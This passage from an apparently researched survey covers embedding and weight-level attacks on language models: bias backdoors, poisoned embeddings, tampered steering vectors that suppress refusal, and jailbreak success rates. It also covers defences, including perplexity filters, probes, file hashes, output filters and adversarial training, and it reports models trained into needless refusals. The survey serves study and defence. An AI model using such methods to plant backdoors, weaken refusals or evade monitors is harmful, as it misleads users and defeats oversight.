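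The pirate test is the most relevant to toxic text, because the model answered different questions in a style the attacker had chosen. An abusive style might be just as easy to plant, but this would need testing, because developers train chat models to avoid abuse and have no reason to train them to avoid pirate speech.

The same technique has legitimate uses. For example, a developer can publish a model in which a secret token always produces a known reply, then use that token to check whether someone else's product is a copy of the model.

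In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's publisher who wanted to sway public opinion could use backdoors to make Llama-2-7B-Chat more negative or more positive about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. One of their methods was EmbedX. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), EmbedX ties many tokens to one optimised embedding, so that any of them activates the backdoor. Several of the triggers Das and colleagues used were everyday words, so a user could activate a backdoor by accident.

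GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each reply from 0 to 1. The unaltered model averaged 0.13. With EmbedX, it averaged about 0.22 when the target attitude was negative and 0.12 when it was positive, which suggests that the increase came from the target attitude and not just from disturbing an embedding. The score hardly changed whether 5% or all of the training data was poisoned.

A method triggered by the topic itself, without a special token, reached 0.48. It was trained on replies from GPT-4, a more capable model, so the comparison isn't quite fair to EmbedX. Still, an attacker who controls the training can apparently do more by retraining the model on slanted answers than by manipulating embeddings.

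None of the methods made the model much more positive. The lowest score for any topic was 0.10, but the scale measures negativity, so it may not distinguish a neutral reply from a very positive one. The topics also limit what the test can show about social bias. A model that disparages a politician or a company is biased in the everyday sense, but it isn't necessarily treating one social group worse than another.

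### Code that changes embeddings at run time

The attack in *Embedding Poisoning* uses code hidden in the model's package. The attacker prepares a list of harmful requests and finds a change to the embeddings that makes the model answer each one. When a user makes a request on the list, the code applies the stored change. If the matching works, a user who never asks for anything harmful should see no difference. The victim is more likely to be a business that offers the model to the public and relies on its refusals.

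The average success rate of 96.43% came from 150 requests and probably overstates how often the attack would work on a victim's copy. The attacker's program tried about 42 changes per request on average and stopped as soon as a judge model labelled a reply harmful. The model chose its words partly at random, so a change that worked during the search might not work when a user later made the same request. When the model always picked the most probable token, the average fell to 77.7%. This figure is a better guide because the same request and stored change should then produce the same reply.

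Even this lower figure measures compliance, not abuse or bias. It also applies only to requests on the list, and a user who rephrased one might not trigger the code.

### Steering vectors with a hidden effect

People also share steering vectors, along with the pairs of example texts used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) showed that small changes to those texts could give a vector a second effect. The researchers replaced 4% to 6% of the words, mostly with near-synonyms, in the example texts for vectors meant to make a model reply in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or with bold text. The edits turned each vector partly toward the direction that suppresses refusal.

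Recomputing the vector from the downloaded texts doesn't reveal the manipulation, because the published vector was computed from those texts and the two will match. Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to look for harmful or altered entries, flagged 17 of 960.

The researchers tested the vectors on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and vector. They counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three model judges labeled it harmful, and instructed the judges to label incoherent replies as safe. With the tampered vectors, the models gave harmful replies to 20% to 55% of requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors of the same kind at the same strength.

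On harmless requests, the tampered vectors produced the advertised behavior about as well as the clean ones. The largest changes were improvements of 11 and 8 points. The exception was the lowercase vector on Gemma, which worked only 14% of the time even before tampering, so a careful user would have rejected it. With the clean version of that vector, Gemma also gave harmful replies to 25% of requests, which shows that a steering vector can weaken refusals even when nobody has tampered with it.

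A user can protect against this attack by removing the part of the vector that points along the refusal direction. If the vector is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), removing that part leaves (0, 4). On average, this defence eliminated 82% of the increase in harmful replies and barely affected the advertised behaviour. The researchers also simulated an attacker who tries to evade such a defence by limiting how far the vector points toward suppressing refusal. In their test of the most successful combination, this limit eliminated more than 90% of the increase in harmful replies.

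This defence works because the user knows which direction to remove. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tampered only with refusal. If an attacker instead turned a vector toward disparaging a particular group, removing the refusal direction might make no difference. The user would need to suspect this bias and compute a direction for it.

### Laboratory results and real incidents

In all these studies, researchers altered the files themselves and tested them in a laboratory on their own prompts. The results show what a tampered file could do, but not how often people have published one.

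A tampered file could spread through channels that already exist. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can load a downloaded steering vector with a single command, and that Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several well-known models. But download counts only indicate how many people a tampered file might reach. To confirm an incident, investigators would need to find an altered file that someone had passed off as sound and show how it affected its users. The thousands of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed would not count as such incidents, because people search for them by that description and know what they are downloading.

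### Tokens that training barely touched

Some embeddings cause problems without anyone tampering with them. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for under-trained tokens, whose embeddings barely changed during training. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before training the model, and it can include strings that hardly ever occur in the training text. When the toy model trains on "the soup was", the embedding of "awful" has a gradient of zero because the word isn't in the input. The embedding of a token that almost never appears therefore stays close to its arbitrary initial values.

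When a user types such a token, the model receives a vector that its layers never learned to interpret, and the reply may be erratic. As with a backdoor, the model works normally until a particular token appears. But nobody chose this vector to produce a particular reply, so there is no reason to expect abusive text rather than nonsense or a change of subject.

The paper's title alludes to a 2023 blog post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins about "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known of these tokens. Reports that such tokens provoke insults are anecdotal. To show that the tokens make toxic text more likely, researchers would need to score many replies for toxicity and compare how often toxic replies follow these tokens and ordinary rare words.

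Under-trained tokens also make backdoors harder to find, because a rare token's unusual embedding may result from too little training rather than tampering.

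## How manipulations are detected

Which manipulations a defender can detect depends on whether they can examine the prompt, the model file, or both. A gibberish trigger is visible in the prompt but leaves the model file unchanged. A backdoor changes the file, but its trigger may be an ordinary word that doesn't stand out in a prompt. Someone who runs a model on their own can switch off any detector, so detection is useful mainly to companies that host models and to people who rely on someone else's files or services.

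### Perplexity filters for prompts

Searches such as greedy coordinate gradient usually produce gibberish, so a filter can reject prompts with high perplexity. The filter can score the whole prompt at once, or it can score short windows and reject the prompt if any window is too improbable. If a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3, followed by a ten-token trigger with an average loss of 9, the average over all 40 tokens is 4.5, which gives a perplexity of about 90. The trigger alone has a perplexity of about 8,100, so it stands out much more in a ten-token window.

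Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed perplexity filters on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so that no unaltered request would trigger the filter. The filters caught virtually every prompt with an optimised trigger attached. But the plain filter also wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a high of 16% on one model. A service could not refuse that many harmless prompts, but it could send flagged prompts for a second check.

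The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows about the filter and adds a perplexity penalty to the search. Most of the resulting triggers got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one, and a stronger penalty made the attack ineffective. Triggers that were both fluent and effective were therefore hard to find with the search methods available in 2023.

Newer attack methods produce more fluent triggers. AutoDAN builds a trigger one token at a time and favours tokens that read naturally, while AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write the triggers. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attack prompts from five methods, including these two, and compared them with 1,012 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts, some in languages other than English, had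 perplexities that matched those of the fluent attacks.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain perplexity gave between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models, which was almost inevitable because the attacks and harmless prompts were matched on perplexity. The result shows that no perplexity threshold can separate fluent attacks from equally unusual harmless prompts, but it doesn't show how the filter would do on everyday traffic. Windowed filters did better, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.91.

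Alshaalan and Rodrigues looked for a sustained change in entropy instead of a single spike. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Their detector compares the entropy at each token with typical values for the service's own fixed instructions, then keeps a running total of the differences, resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative. For example, if the differences for four ordinary tokens are −0.5, 0.8, −1.0 and 0.3, the total goes 0, 0.8, 0, 0.3. If each token of a trigger then adds 1.0, which is only slightly more than the largest ordinary difference, the total climbs to 1.3, 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag the text at the fourth trigger token.

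This method had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.77 for the windowed filter, but did slightly worse than the filter on Vicuna-7B. Most of the benefit seems to come from the running total, because the AUROC on Llama 2 rose to 0.92 when the researchers replaced entropy with the ordinary loss of each token. About a fifth of the entropy version's alarms on Llama 2 were for harmless prompts, even though half the prompts in the test were attacks.

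None of these filters can detect a continuous attack, because perplexity is calculated from the probability of each token, and a free vector is not a token and has no such probability. If the attacker changes the embeddings of the request itself, the filter scores the original wording, which is fluent. A classifier based on the request's meaning might still flag it if the wording is openly harmful.

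### Distance to the nearest token

After an ordinary lookup, every input vector is an exact copy of a row in the embedding table. A defender can therefore measure how far each vector is from the closest row and flag any that are too far away.

In the toy model, tokens are at least 0.63 apart. The optimised vector (0.6, 0.6) is √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45 from its nearest token, "soup", at (1.0, 0.4). A check that flags vectors more than 0.1 from their nearest token would therefore flag it. The defender could also replace the vector with the embedding of "soup", which would lower the probability of "awful" from 32.4% back to 20.7%. But a vector at (0.95, 0.43) would pass the check because it is 0.06 from "soup".

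The threshold therefore needs to be much smaller than the gaps between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives these gaps for BERT-tiny, a very small model with 30,522 tokens, measuring each gap as the largest difference between two tokens' embeddings in any single number. The median gap between a token and its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the smallest is 0.030. The paper studies continuous changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which are at most 7% of the smallest gap. If a service should receive only text, the check can be strict because it has to allow only for rounding errors.

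*Embedding Poisoning* proposes that future research try mapping vectors back to their nearest tokens, but does not test this. The closest evidence comes from the rounding experiments described earlier. Schwinn and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, found that rounding undid much or all of their attacks. Those experiments did not measure how often a detector would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

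Some attacks should be easy to detect by checking whether the input vectors resemble ordinary token embeddings. The attack by Schwinn and colleagues places no limit on the size of the vectors. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that in a similar attack, the optimised vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. When the researchers held one such vector to normal length, it was still relatively far from any real token. An attacker who knew about the check could stay closer to real tokens, but would then have fewer vectors to choose from.

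The check would also flag legitimate inputs. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes optimised vectors that protect a model from instructions hidden in documents. The absolute values in these vectors add up to about 100 times the total for ordinary embeddings. Image vectors also differ from text vectors. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the vectors for images and captions pointed in almost unrelated directions, and a linear classifier could tell them apart 99.9% of the time.

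A check that input vectors match rows of the embedding table would also flag legitimate soft prompts and images. An operator could keep a list of approved soft prompts, but can't list every image in advance. Exempting all images would let through the optimised ones that Qi and colleagues used to elicit abusive text. The check also needs a trustworthy embedding table, because a vector from an altered row would still match that row perfectly, and it has to run after any code that could change the vectors. A service that doesn't need vector input can avoid much of this by accepting only text.

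### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. To train one, developers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the state at one or more layers, and fit weights that give the harmful requests higher scores. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, like the classifier that separated refused words from accepted ones, but applies it to states that already reflect the surrounding words. A probe adds little computation because the model computes these states anyway.

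In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a simple probe, the improved probe they selected for further tests, and a language model that judged the text of each prompt.

| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks detected** | | | |
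| Short requests | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Requests that build up over a conversation | 36.7% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Requests altered with known jailbreaks | 29.5% | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Requests that Gemini rewrote as stories | 52.4% | 57.5% | 79.4% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
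| Harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Those prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens on average, nearly all harmless computer code, so a short harmful request barely changed the average. The improved probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The known jailbreaks included optimised triggers, so the 97.6% figure is relevant to trigger attacks, but it isn't a separate detection rate for them.

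The false alarms were most common where harmless and harmful requests resemble each other. A student asking how a famous break-in worked may use the same words as someone planning one. The researchers chose thresholds that would rarely flag ordinary traffic and accepted more mistakes on questions about security. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports similar strengths and weaknesses for a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. When set to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the probe was almost as hard to evade as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

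A probe can score well just by learning which words are common in harmful requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests for this with pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, and keeps the threshold from the original training data. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses several other tests, such as checking whether a probe reacts to the frequency of particular tokens. It also calculates the detection rate only on replies that a judge labelled harmful, so failed attacks don't count towards a probe's score.

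Adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, have defeated some probes. Continuous attacks are a particular concern because an attacker who can choose the input vectors has a lot of control over the internal states that follow. Kramár and colleagues tested only text, so their rates may not apply to continuous attacks. Their probes also detect requests for harmful help, so developers would need to train a probe on examples of abuse to find abusive text. When a model gives a biased answer to a harmless question, the request contains nothing for a probe of this kind to detect.

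### Checks on model files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, so a user who compares the code for their copy with the one the publisher released can detect any change, including a single altered embedding, without knowing what to look for.

A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, warns that a hash is of little use unless the user can verify where it came from, since an attacker can publish a correct hash for a malicious file. A digital signature from the publisher solves that problem. But neither a hash nor a signature would reveal a backdoor that the publisher had planted, as in the scenario that Das and colleagues studied.

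The hash also has to cover everything that affects the model's output. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in the computation graph, the part of some model files that lists which calculations to perform. A hash of the weights alone would miss them. *BadEngram* (2026) makes a related point about models that store some of their knowledge in separate memory tables. It introduces a program that checks all these parts against a signed list before loading the model. In a test on a full-size Qwen model, the program accepted the clean version and rejected the altered one.

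Chat templates also need checking. A template is a short program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions before the model processes them, so a tampered template can insert instructions the user never sees. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) recommends comparing the template in a downloaded file with the publisher's original, which is easy because templates are readable text.

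Hashes are much less useful for modified copies. Compressing a model changes nearly all of its numbers, so the popular compressed versions of Llama 2 can't match Meta's hash. A user can instead subtract the publisher's embedding table from the copy's table, row by row. If someone changed the toy model's embedding for "soup" from (1.0, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), the result would be (−0.4, 0.2) for that row and zero for every other row. In a compressed copy, rounding would make every row differ slightly, but an unusually large difference could still stand out.

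Further training complicates the comparison because it changes embeddings too. But it should barely change the embeddings of rare tokens, so a large change to one of those would be suspicious.

A model's other weights may have been altered even if its embedding table is unchanged. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, by changing roughly 5,600 of them (about 0.0002%), which made the model write a chosen word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position tested. Testing the model's behaviour would probably have missed the change, but comparing all the weights with a clean copy revealed a large outlier.

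Finding a backdoor without a clean copy is harder. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". It could therefore help investigators find altered files, but couldn't confirm that a file was clean. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that language models could identify edited models when given the whole model file but no clean copy. The test used 114 edited and 103 clean files, but the edited ones were variants of only three models, so the method might not work as well on others.

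Users can also refuse to run code that comes with a model and load only the weights into software they already trust. This would stop the attack in *Embedding Poisoning*, which depends on that code, but it would not remove a backdoor from the weights.

Hosting platforms offer some protection, mostly against conventional threats. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, leaked passwords and access keys, and unsafe instructions in a file format that can run code as it loads. Altering an embedding only changes numerical values, which these scans are not designed to flag. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* suggests that platforms also scan templates for typical signs of a backdoor, but warns that an attacker can rewrite the template to avoid known patterns while keeping its effect.

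### Testing a deployed system

A model with an unaltered file can still produce manipulated answers if someone tampers with the software that runs it. The steering attack by Hashmi and colleagues left the weights and prompts unchanged, so auditing them would not reveal it. *Embedding Poisoning* recommends searching the running program for hooks, pieces of code that can change a layer's output. Hooks also have legitimate uses, so finding one would not prove an attack.

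An outside auditor can look for a change in behaviour by putting the same questions to the deployed system and a clean copy, with the same settings, and comparing the answers. On the main BBQ test, steering made the model name the targeted group 17.6 percentage points more often. With 100 questions for each system, the standard error would be about 6 points, so a 17.6-point rise would be fairly strong evidence of a change. Detecting a two-point rise reliably would take thousands of questions. The auditor also has to test the right group, and checking many groups increases the chance of a false alarm.

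Someone who controls the server may try to recognise when the model is being tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than advertised, including those that detect benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model, or switch between models at random. It found that statistical tests on the replies could withstand some of these tricks but not others. Comparing token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

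*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that uses prompts resembling ordinary traffic to make it harder to recognise. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among the others. With 99 replies from the trusted copy, a reply from an identical model is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. If the service's replies keep landing near one end, the two systems probably differ.

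These methods are meant to detect a substituted model, but they might also detect steering, because it changes the distribution of replies. They would work less well if the attacker changed only answers about one group, because most prompts would show no difference. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that tests based only on outputs are already less reliable when two models behave alike.

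Operators can also monitor replies as the model writes them. Some services use a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the acceptance rate to detect backdoors. When a trigger makes the main model write what the attacker wants, a clean draft model doesn't predict the change, so the acceptance rate shifts. The method requires no extra computation by either model, and *SpecGuard* argues that an attacker can hide the signal only by weakening the backdoor. But a backdoor that slightly changes a reply's tone might produce only a weak signal.

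### Filtering the output

A classifier that checks the model's reply can detect harmful content whether the attacker changed the prompt, the vectors or the file. Developers can use a toxicity classifier to look for abuse, or a model such as Llama Guard to apply a broader policy. *Embedding Poisoning* reports an accuracy of 93.9% and a false-alarm rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3, compared with 80.5% and 15.2% for GPT-4.

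A service that filtered its output with Llama Guard 3 would have flagged every successful reply in that paper, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only when Llama Guard 3 labelled the reply harmful. An attacker could still search for harmful replies that the classifier misses. For example, it labelled tips for manipulating slot machines as safe, while the HarmBench judge often labelled them harmful.

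An output filter should run separately from the model it checks, because an intruder who can alter the model's internal states may also be able to switch off a filter in the same program. The filter will also miss politely worded bias, because it checks one reply at a time instead of comparing replies.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It will raise 95 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real.

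Test results can hide this problem because most tests contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the first version of Llama Guard on 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks. It caught 85% of the attacks, and 77% of its alerts were correct. That works out to about 615 true alerts and 184 false ones, which means it wrongly flagged 1.1% of the prompts that weren't attacks. At the same error rates, less than 1% of its alerts on the million requests above would be correct.

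The next table applies the same calculation to the improved probe for Gemini and to a request classifier in *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity. The classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak collection and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
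| Hypothetical detector | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 |
| Llama Guard, first version | 85% | 1.1% | 85 | About 11,000 |
| Improved Gemini probe, short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 91 | About 7,000 |
| WildJailbreak request classifier | 88.9% | 6.7% | 89 | About 67,000 |

These detectors were tested on different attacks and different harmless prompts, so the table can't be used to rank them. The last row probably makes its detector look worse than it would be in everyday use, because the harmless requests in that test resembled attacks. The test also included only 210 harmless requests.

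Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the setting in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, would produce about 1,000 false alerts in a million requests. Many services therefore use a low-compute detector to choose which requests need a slower check. Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

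If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 10,094 alerts from the hypothetical service, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, assuming the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But if both react to the word "exploit", the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms about harmless security questions.

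## Training models to withstand embedding attacks

Training changes a model's weights, so any protection it adds is part of the file people download, whereas they can leave out a separate detector. Researchers have trained models to refuse even when someone has perturbed their vectors, and have tried to make that training hard to undo. These defenses work fairly well against attacks that use text, but much less well against people who have the weights.

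### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem takes the attacker's side and looks for the most damaging change to the input within a set limit. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite that change. The developer wants the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ; y)]

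where x is the input, y the wanted reply, δ the change, ε the largest size allowed for it, and L the loss. Each update to the weights can alter which δ is worst, so the developer has to keep solving the inner problem throughout training.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted this to chat models. Their inner step perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful reply as probable as possible. Their outer step then minimises

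−log p(safe reply | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term of the loss rewards the model for refusing under attack, the second penalises it for complying, and the third keeps it useful. Suppose that under the worst perturbation the safe reply has a probability of 10% and the harmful one 40%. The first two terms add up to 2.30 − 0.92 = 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the sum falls to −1.39. The second term can keep falling without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, and models trained too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for lowering either of the first two terms past a certain point.

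The limit ε determines what the model learns. In the toy model, an attacker who can move the embedding of "soup" by at most 0.1 can raise the probability of "awful" from 20.7% to only 23.1%. With a limit of 0.45, they can raise it to 32.5%. A limit above 0.63 would let them turn "soup" into "good", its nearest neighbour, and the model would have to learn to respond in the same way to two different words. Similarly, if the limit for a chat model is so large that perturbed harmful requests can have the same embeddings as harmless ones, the only safe policy is to refuse both.

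Perturbing embeddings also reduces the computation needed to find attacks during training. R2D2, an earlier method from the HarmBench team, trained a model against text triggers found with greedy coordinate gradient. Even with a shortened search, each trigger update took 2,565 forward runs of the model and five gradient calculations. The embedding attack took ten of each, about 128 times fewer in total. Over the full training run, the two methods that Xhonneux and colleagues tested took about 300 and 700 times less computation than R2D2, partly because they also used fewer training steps and smaller batches.

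### Continuous adversarial training in 2024

The first method, CAT, uses the three terms above. The second, CAPO, drops the ordinary requests and instead penalises the model for drifting too far from its original preferences between safe and harmful replies. The table shows how often two text attacks succeeded. In one of them, PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request until the target complies. The conversation score is a mark out of 10 given by a language model. The last column covers 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story".

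| Model | Training | Trigger search succeeded | PAIR succeeded | Conversation score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
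| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |

The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so one request moves a rate by 2.5 points. (The 99% for Zephyr can't be a share of 40, and the paper's main text gives PAIR's success against R2D2 as 40% instead of 60%.) Even so, the drop in trigger success is too large and consistent to be chance. The drop also depends on the perturbations, since trigger success changed by at most one request when the researchers ran the CAPO training without any attack. On Gemma, one large perturbation step worked about as well as ten small ones.

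Every protected model scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on conversation than the original. Needless refusals varied more. Phi-3-Mini with CAT refused about a third of the harmless requests, and R2D2 refused more than half. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Polite phrasing got it to answer harmful requests just as easily, so it had apparently learned to refuse a style of sentence.

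Standard knowledge tests can miss this because evaluators usually run them without the chat template. Without the template, R2D2 scored slightly higher than the original Zephyr on one such test. With it, R2D2 refused 308 of the test's 5,700 questions, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings largely protected models against text attacks. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under trigger search, though their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models to calculate it. The effect of ε is unclear. Larger values are associated with more robustness and less usefulness in the main text, but the appendix describes the reverse. Either way, there is a tradeoff between robustness and usefulness.

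The training did not protect against the continuous attack that Schwinn and colleagues described, which puts no limit on the size of the vectors. Models trained this way resisted perturbations within the limit used in training, but the attacker's loss fell to zero on all of them when there was no limit.

### Perturbing the internal state

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation deeper into the model, to its internal states. These states represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so the researchers expected training there to affect more of the mechanisms that produce harmful replies. In the inner step, they add vectors of limited size to the internal states at four layers, only at the positions of the prompt, and choose the vectors that make a harmful reply most likely.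 In the outer step, they train the model to refuse despite those vectors.

Researchers compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two other versions, one with extra refusal training and one that combined that training with perturbations to its embeddings and internal states.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
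| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt trigger | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient trigger | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Trigger after many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it increased the attack's success rate. The perturbations reduced the remaining successes by half or more. They lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, with far fewer needless refusals than under R2D2. The Llama 3 comparison has no version with perturbed embeddings alone, so it can't isolate the benefit of the deeper perturbations. The Llama 2 comparison includes that version, and adding the deeper perturbations gave the best average resistance.

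The absolute rates may be too high, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" flagged by their judge model were false. In manual tests, they also found that asking about a weapon as part of a history lesson could still get an answer. None of the six attacks in the table optimises free vectors, so the table does not show how well the model would withstand a continuous attack.

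Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors, which may be its most useful application for people who download altered models. They tested it on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret trigger. The defender knew roughly what the harmful behaviour was but did not know the trigger. With the trigger present, one model's replies averaged −12.9 on an automated safety score. Ordinary training on preferred answers raised the average to −8.7, and adding internal perturbations raised it to +2.7. The perturbations can produce the harmful behaviour without the trigger, which allows training to correct it. The researchers did not test the method on backdoors that sit in a single altered embedding.

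### Circuit breakers and a second test

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained the model so that when it starts writing something harmful, its internal state shifts to one from which it can't continue writing it, and the reply turns into a refusal or nonsense. They did this without searching for attacks.

The training uses harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the model's new internal state and its original one, with negative values counted as zero. If the original state was (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the loss is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the new state is (4, −3), the loss is zero, its minimum. On harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two states, which trains the model to leave its original state unchanged.

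Ordinary performance declined only slightly. Conversation scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral-7B and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3-8B. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and nearly tripled for Llama, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Trigger attacks succeeded on 11.2% of harmful requests for Mistral, down from 88.7%, and on 2.5% for Llama, down from 44.5%. More surprisingly, a continuous attack on the input embeddings succeeded only 15.7% of the time for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama, compared with 92.1% and 80.4% for the original models.

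Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted those last figures. In other fields, an attacker who can change the input without limit nearly always succeeds, so a low success rate may mean the attack was weak. They reran the test on the published models with a more stable way of updating the vectors and a better starting point. They then let the attacker collect 20 replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

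| Test | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better updates and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Same attack, any of 20 replies counts | 100% | 100% |

The first change shows that the original attack was weak. The second change partly reflects how successes are counted, but counting any success is fair when an attacker can discard the failures. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the replies and found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, but the attack had also produced truly harmful replies to the same request.

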